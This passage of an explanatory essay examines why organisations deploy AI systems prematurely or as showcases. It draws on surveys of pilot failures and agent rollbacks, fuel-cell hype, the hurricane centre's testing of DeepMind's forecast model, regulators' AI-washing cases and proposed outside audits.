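Many people concluded from cases like these that nearly all business AI fails. The most popular statistic comes from *The GenAI Divide* (2025), a report by NANDA, a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that develops technology for networks of AI agents. Its researchers reviewed more than 300 public AI projects, interviewed people from 52 organisations, and surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences. They wrote that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI, which produces text or images. News reports often turned this into a claim that 95% of pilots had failed.

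The report's own figures don't support that claim. For task-specific AI tools, 60% of organisations had looked into them, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had successfully put one into use. The 95% therefore includes organisations that never ran a pilot. Among those that did, the success rate was 25% (5 / 20). For general-purpose chatbots, 50% had run a pilot and 40% had put one into use, a success rate of 80%.

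Success meant a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit, in the opinion of users or executives. A tool that saved everyone ten minutes a day might not have qualified, and one that took longer to show results than the few months the research covered would not have. People who attend industry conferences aren't a random sample of managers, and the report recommended agents that learn from use, a technology close to NANDA's own work. The figure is still some evidence that pilots often fail, but it doesn't show whether companies deployed systems too early, because a pilot that ends without deployment may have prevented a premature one.

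In 2026, Sinch, which sells cloud communications services to businesses, reported that 74% of enterprises had rolled back or shut down a customer-facing AI agent. Sinch commissioned the survey, according to ITPro's *AI agents aren’t cutting it in customer service*. It covered 2,527 senior decision-makers in ten countries and six industries (Carey, 2026, *New Sinch Data Reveals 74% of Enterprises Have Rolled Back AI Agents*).

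The rollback rate applies only to organisations that had launched an agent, according to CXM's *Most Enterprises Have Had to Pull a Live AI Agent Offline*. Since 62% of respondents had agents running, about 46% of the whole sample had probably rolled one back, or somewhat more if some had shut down their only agent. The rollback rate ranged from 66% in technology to 85% in professional services.

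A rollback can mean abandoning an agent for good or taking it offline for an afternoon. The survey also counted companies, not agents, which makes a large difference if each company has several. If every company had ten agents, and each agent had the same independent chance *r* of being rolled back, then 74% of companies would have rolled back at least one when

1 − (1 − *r*)¹⁰ = 0.74, so *r* ≈ 0.126.

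In that case, companies would never have rolled back 87% of their agents.

The rollback rate was higher, 81%, among organisations with mature rules for governing AI, according to CX Dive. It also reports that nearly a third of respondents named the exposure of customers' data as the leading cause, 22% named false answers or risk to the brand, and 16% said they couldn't work out what had gone wrong. Better-governed companies may notice more faults and have a way to switch an agent off, or they may have strengthened their rules after an earlier failure. Either would make a high rollback rate a poor measure of carelessness. Still, many of these companies seem to have discovered basic problems, such as leaks of customers' data, only after customers were using the system.

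Jitterbit's *The State of Agentic AI & Automation* gives almost the opposite impression. Of the more than 1,500 businesses it covers, only 2.5% reported that their AI projects had failed or lost money, and over three-quarters reported moderate to high value. Both companies' results could be accurate, since a business can withdraw one bad agent and be pleased with its other nine. But executives may also be reluctant to call a project they approved a failure. Both surveys suit their publishers, because Sinch sells services to companies that want reliable customer communications and Jitterbit sells software for connecting and automating business systems. Neither survey asked the customers who had dealt with the agents.

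### After the excitement fades

Fuel cells suggest that the damage a series of public retreats does to a whole field can be limited. Ruef and Markard (2005) studied expectations of fuel cells that would heat and power buildings. Around 2000, German-language newspapers wrote about the "power station in the basement" as if it were about to go on sale. Some manufacturers missed their 2001 target, but the press continued to predict success. By 2003 it was reporting that the devices lasted about two years, compared with twenty for ordinary heating, and cost at least €20,000 per kilowatt of electrical output. One manufacturer thought €1,000 would be competitive.

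Press coverage of fuel cells peaked in 2001 and then collapsed. The number of specialist conference days peaked a year later and fell only moderately. One reason is that conferences can take up to two years to organise and funded projects usually run for a fixed period. Several heating companies had also entered the field during the hype, and almost every German state eventually had a support programme for hydrogen and fuel cells. Ruef and Markard concluded in 2010 that the disappointment had left innovation largely unaffected. People expected less of the devices but still believed in the broader vision of clean energy. Promises made during the hype had also become requirements, backed by institutions that outlasted it.

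Other studies found more of an effect. Konrad, Markard and colleagues (2012), in *Strategic responses to fuel cell hype and disappointment*, found that the pace and direction of fuel cell work both changed. Organisations' responses depended on how the technology fitted their strategy, how much they needed outsiders' approval, and their role in the field. Bakker and Budde, in *The Potential and Risks of Technological Hypes*, describe hydrogen researchers who struggled to raise private money after a decade of hype and blamed their own earlier promises. Sulzer Hexis, a Swiss pioneer of fuel cells for buildings, announced in 2005 that it was closing.

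Persistence isn't always good for a field either. Some specialists worried that support for fuel cells was diverting money and attention from similarly efficient ways of producing heat and power. These studies also measured research and development, which can usefully continue for years after a device has disappointed. That is quite different from a hospital using a bad triage tool for years because it still believes in AI.

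### Was the idea just too early?

Some abandoned uses later become practical. Japanese companies began selling fuel cells for homes in 2009 and eventually sold more than 400,000, with help from subsidies. AI has improved much faster than fuel cells, so an AI system's failure in 2021 may reveal little about what a newer model can do.

Drive-through ordering is a good candidate for a second attempt. McDonald's and IBM began their work before powerful language models were widely available, and later models are far better at understanding unusual requests. By August 2025, Taco Bell was using voice AI at more than 500 restaurants. But its head of technology told the Wall Street Journal that the company was reconsidering where to use it, and that people might do better at very busy restaurants. Handling a queue of impatient drivers, some of whom deliberately try to confuse the system, may be harder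 than understanding unusual requests.

Reports of success in this business also need checking. In January 2025, the US Securities and Exchange Commission found that Presto, another supplier of drive-through AI, had misled investors by saying its system removed the need for human order-takers, when the vast majority of orders needed human help. A restaurant that saw only the finished orders could easily have concluded that the technology was ready.

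Better language models would have helped Zillow less, because it had to predict house prices months ahead and buy from people who knew more about their homes than it did. Commonwealth Bank's main problem was miscalculating how many people it still needed, rather than the technology. A better bot might have made the same job cuts workable, but the bank would still have had to count the calls correctly.

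A later system may work where an earlier one failed. That wouldn't make the earlier deployment any less premature, but it is a reason for an organisation to keep a record of the errors after a retreat. A restaurant chain that recorded which orders its system got wrong can test a new model on the same orders within days. If it called the deployment a successful pilot and discarded the results, it will have to discover the same faults again, probably while serving customers.

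## How can a showcase be recognised, and what would weaken the incentive?

Outsiders rarely see the emails that would show why an organisation launched an AI system, but they can often find out how it prepared. The six questions below are better for detecting premature deployments than for detecting showcases, because people who are overconfident or short of money skip the same steps as people who want to impress.

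| Question | How a bad answer could point to a showcase | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Did anyone set a pass mark before launch? | No test result could have stopped the launch | Nobody knew yet what good performance would look like |
| Who chose the date? | The people planning the publicity chose it, and testing had to fit | A rival's launch, a school term or the end of a budget year |
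| Did the test conditions match real use? | The testers picked cases that would impress an audience | Realistic data were scarce, private or expensive |
| Can the evaluator stop the project? | The evaluator reports to whoever announced the system | The organisation is too small to separate the two jobs |
| Will the deployer publish bad results? | Only successes reach the public | Lawyers fear lawsuits, or the results would help attackers |
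| Is there a plan for withdrawal? | Stopping would embarrass someone, so nobody has discussed it | Everyone honestly expects the system to work |

An outsider can usually learn the most about motive from how the date was chosen, especially by also asking what would happen if the tests ran late. The test conditions are the least informative, because realistic tests cost more whatever the motive.

Some good answers are more convincing than others. By Spence's reasoning, giving an evaluator a veto, or promising before the results are known to publish them, is a more believable sign of quality than a launch. A pass mark is less convincing because the deployer can set it low, and so is a withdrawal plan, because it takes almost no effort to write. A deployer could give any of these answers and still want publicity.

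### Forecasting hurricanes

The US National Hurricane Center gives good answers to most of the questions. Every six hours it forecasts the position and wind speed of each storm in the Atlantic and eastern Pacific up to five days ahead, drawing on many computer models. In 2025 it began using AI models, including one from Google DeepMind that learned from decades of past weather instead of solving the equations of atmospheric physics. Google had plenty to gain from publicity. Google DeepMind's *How we're supporting better tropical cyclone prediction with AI* (2025) announced the partnership and a new public website, and its *WeatherNext* (2026) described the company's later results as a "historic breakthrough".

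The centre already had experience of setting pass marks. Brown, Nance and colleagues (2023), in *User-Responsive Diagnostic Forecast Evaluation Approaches*, describe how the centre chose experimental models from 2010 to 2014, before the current AI models existed. The main way for a model to qualify was to predict storms' tracks 3–4% better than the previous year's three best models. The centre's own errors had been falling by about that much each year, so a new model had to offer about a year's worth of improvement. Models could also qualify in other ways, such as by being unusually consistent, and the guidelines were vaguer about wind speed.

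Independent evaluators at the National Center for Atmospheric Research tested the candidate models on storms from two or three past seasons and reported by the end of May. The hurricane centre then decided which models its forecasters would see from August, when the season gets busy. The timetable followed the hurricane season, and if a model failed, the centre left it out and forecasters carried on with the others.

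The tests also matched the conditions forecasters work under. Some models take so long to run that their results arrive about an hour after the forecast is due. For these models, the evaluators scored an older run adjusted to the storm's latest position, because that is what forecasters would have had in time.

Less has been published about the pass mark for DeepMind's model. The National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* describes thorough testing before any operational use but gives no figure. Google tested the model on storms from 2023 and 2024, and researchers at Colorado State University found it at least comparable with the best existing models. Forecasters consulted it alongside other models in 2025. In 2026 the centre added it to some of its consensus aids, which combine several models' forecasts, according to eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane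 forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026).

After each season the centre compares every forecast with what the storm did. It also scores a simple baseline, which predicts a storm's path from its current motion and the typical behaviour of past storms. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, give the average errors for 2025 in nautical miles:

| Track forecast | Baseline | Official forecast | DeepMind | Forecasts compared |
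|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Atlantic, 3 days ahead** | 293.5 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 103 |
| **Atlantic, 5 days ahead** | 428.8 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 59 |
| **Eastern Pacific, 3 days ahead** | 230.9 | 52.6 | 45.3 | 87 |
| **Eastern Pacific, 5 days ahead** | 403.7 | 111.9 | 87.3 | 49 |

The centre defines skill as the percentage by which a forecast reduces the baseline's error. For three-day Atlantic tracks, DeepMind's skill was

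100 × (293.5 − 66.5) / 293.5 ≈ 77%,

compared with 72% for the official forecast. Each comparison uses the same set of forecasts for every model, so no model can improve its average by skipping difficult storms. DeepMind did less well on wind speed. Three days ahead, it tied with the official forecast in the Atlantic and was worse in the eastern Pacific, with an average error of 12.9 knots against 10.5.

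The centre published evidence that a computer model had beaten the centre's forecasters, and reported that it had missed both of its official accuracy targets for the Atlantic. It was less frank in its publicity, since Hogsett told the public that the official forecast was better than any individual model.

DeepMind's lead grew in 2026. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that through 6 September its five-day track forecasts were up to 30% more accurate than the official ones, and its wind speed forecasts were about as accurate. In October, Hurricane Isaias struck Destin, Florida. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) reports that three days ahead, DeepMind predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours, while the leading physics-based systems predicted landfall too far west and at least a day late.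 These results are preliminary, and the Atlantic evidence is thin because the 2026 season had only ten named storms, of which Isaias was the only hurricane (NOAA, *Hurricane season wrap-up*, 2026).

The people scoring the model are not fully independent of it, because Cangialosi, Martinez and James Franklin, the retired official who compiled the 2026 figures, co-wrote Google's paper on it. But the scoring rules are much older than the partnership, and Google has published the model's code and weights, so outsiders can rerun the model on past storms.

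The centre could also withdraw the model fairly easily. It reviews its consensus aids before each season, the physics-based models are still running, and a forecaster who distrusts DeepMind's prediction for a particular storm can ignore it.

The hurricane forecasting deployment was well validated and also brought its developer a lot of publicity. Few other deployers could copy it exactly, because a hurricane forecast proves right or wrong within five days and the forecasting centre has decades of past storms to test on. A hospital, by contrast, may never learn whether a patient its triage tool ranked fifth should have been ranked second.

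### The same questions in New York

New York's MyCity chatbot does badly on all six. Officials launched it at a publicity event, with no known pass mark or end date. The usability tests before the launch couldn't show whether its legal advice was right. The city's auditors had no power to switch it off, and the technology office published a flattering accuracy rate.

Most of these answers show only that the launch was premature. The choice of date suggests a showcase, but officials who sincerely trusted the chatbot might have chosen the same day. Several of the questions would also have counted against Epic's sepsis model, even though hospitals adopted it with little publicity.

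### Staged release and independent evaluation

In a staged release, a deployer expands a system's use only after the system meets criteria set in advance. This limits the harm from a bad system. The deployer can also announce each stage as the system passes it, so careful testing no longer means giving up publicity.

A live trial matters even after good tests on past cases. For the 2012 hurricane season, eight research groups submitted models. The centre accepted at least one model from seven of the groups, though it accepted no model for every use it was considering. Nance, Brown and colleagues (2012), in *2012 Stream 1.5 Activities*, found that the accepted models generally did no better that season than they had on past storms, and some did worse. They wondered whether the 2012 storms were unusual. Another likely reason is that some models were accepted because they had been lucky on past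 storms.

Deploying in stages does little to weaken the incentive if most of the praise comes with the first stage, or if the deployer can quietly change the criteria for moving to the next one. Publishing the criteria beforehand makes changes easier to notice. Someone must also be able to refuse the next stage if the criteria aren't met, or they won't constrain the deployer.

Independent evaluation makes it more likely that a failure is found before launch. In the hurricane trials, one group built the models, another measured their performance, and the forecasters' own organisation decided whether to use them. A hospital's chief executive might both evaluate a system and decide whether to use it, without anyone else's involvement. Independent evaluators can also lack the power to stop a launch, like the Google reviewers who reportedly said that Bard wasn't ready.

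An outside evaluator who doesn't know the work may also measure the wrong thing. For Hurricane Lowell, which sideswiped Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's forecasts had much smaller track errors than the official ones, but its early predictions changed far more from one forecast to the next. Lowry explains that the official forecasting centre knowingly gives up some accuracy for consistency, because officials can't order an evacuation and cancel it every six hours. Averages can also hide a weakness in one part of the task. In 2025 the European weather centre's AI model predicted storms' tracks about as well as DeepMind's, but its forecasts of their strength were less accurate than the historical average.

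### Punishing false claims

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which protects investors, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, can make exaggeration more expensive. In March 2024 the SEC brought its first AI-washing cases, against the investment advisers Delphia and Global Predictions, which paid a total of $400,000. That September the FTC announced five cases. One was against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether its work matched a human lawyer's. The company agreed to pay $193,000.

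In 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, who had raised more than $42 million. They alleged that he told investors AI was making purchases when workers in the Philippines were completing them. The FTC also acted that year against Workado, which claimed that its detector of AI-written text was 98% accurate. The agency said its accuracy on general writing was 53%.

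The penalties for companies are small compared with what some can gain. Li's estimates imply that a $4 billion company would gain $10 million by exaggerating. If regulators caught one such company in ten, the fine would have to reach $100 million to cancel that gain. In January 2025 the SEC imposed no fine on Presto, the supplier of drive-through AI. Prison probably worries a founder more than a fine does, but prosecutors have to prove intent.

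These cases also punish false claims rather than premature deployments. A company that uses a bad AI system hasn't lied about using AI, so a ban on falsely claiming to use AI could even encourage a company to rush out a system to make its claim true. Cases about how well a system works address the problem more directly. In November 2024 the FTC accused Evolv, which sells AI weapon scanners, of exaggerating what they could detect. The settlement let some schools that had deployed the scanners cancel their contracts.

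Enforcement also depends on who runs the agencies. In December 2025 the FTC cancelled its 2024 order against Rytr, a writing tool that could produce fake reviews, and said the order burdened innovation. Rytr's case wasn't about exaggerated claims for AI, so the FTC can still pursue companies like Workado over such claims. But the decision suggested the agency would be more cautious about AI cases in 2026.

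### Outside audits

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord, a set of voluntary safety commitments. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the companies have until 31 December to form internal teams and hire external auditors to monitor their models' safety. The accord has no penalties for missing that deadline. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that dates for control standards and board reviews follow in January.

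An audit could weaken the incentive by giving investors and customers something better to reward than a launch. That only works if the auditor can fail a company and outsiders learn of the failure. The accord's first deadline, to hire an auditor by New Year's Eve, requires neither. Whether a company has met it is as easy to check as whether a hospital's triage tool is live. Companies will also choose their auditors before the standards are due, so they can't yet know whether an auditor is qualified to assess them.

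Illinois has gone further with SB 315, signed in July 2026. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers of the most advanced models, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The requirement does not start until 2028. OpenAI released three models in September 2026, so an annual audit can probably reveal more about how a company makes decisions than about any one model.

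Neither measure covers the hospitals, schools and city governments that deploy AI. An auditor might find that OpenAI tests its models well, but that would not show that a city's chatbot built on one of them answers questions about tenancy law correctly.

### Can audits become part of the show?

Meyer and Rowan's theory predicts that organisations will turn audits into ceremonies, and there is good evidence that this happens when a company picks and pays its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat with factories that had to commission pollution audits. Under the usual system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher.

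The researchers randomly assigned auditors to a randomly chosen group of factories, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the pollution limit. The factories then cut their pollution.

The simple remedy is encouraging, but the White House Accord leaves each company to hire its own auditor, as the factories did under the old system. AI audits would also be harder to recheck, because an inspector can measure a chimney's smoke a second time, but there is no agreed way to measure whether a model will deceive its users.

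Secrecy makes it harder to tell whether a safety review is only for show. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order under which developers can volunteer their most advanced models for up to a month of government security checks before release, as Newsday (2026) reports. In a letter published by ARI (2026), a coalition of advocates asked the president to make the framework for these reviews public. There may be good reason to keep some of the tests secret, since a developer could train a model to pass them, but if the whole framework is private, the public can't tell whether there is a pass mark.

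### What strict testing costs

Waiting for perfect evidence could have led to more deaths when Hurricane Melissa, one of the strongest Atlantic storms on record, struck Jamaica in October 2025. Google credits its model with helping the hurricane centre predict Melissa's rapid strengthening and landfall. Hogsett agreed that the AI models gave valuable early guidance, but said older models had done better on some other storms. If the centre had waited for several seasons of live results before giving forecasters DeepMind's model, they would not have had it for Melissa.

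The centre avoided that delay by letting forecasters see the model while it was still experimental, without making them depend on it. New forecasting models usually take years to refine, according to *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026), but DeepMind's was among the best by the end of its first season, and the centre made fuller use of it the next year. In the trials of 2010–2014, the centre also tested experimental models separately so that it could get promising ones to forecasters at least a season earlier than the normal budget and computer systems allowed.

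The worry that strict testing favours large firms is harder to answer. Fortune (2026) reports that companies releasing open-weight models, which anyone can download, were unsure whether they could submit their models for the government's review. Some feared that customers would switch to closed models that looked "government-approved". The review might also limit a company's access to its model for 30 days. This could hurt a start-up more than a large developer, because the start-up may have no other products to sell in the meantime.

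Illinois deals with this by auditing only large developers. That spares small firms the expense, but it would not have protected Los Angeles schools from AllHere, a small supplier that took on more than it could manage. Public testing may work better where many organisations need the same kind of tool. In 2012 the hurricane centre accepted models from the University of Wisconsin and Penn State University as well as from government laboratories. Each group had to run its model on hundreds of past forecasts, which takes a lot of computing time, but it didn't have to hire an auditor or persuade a famous customer to be the first user.
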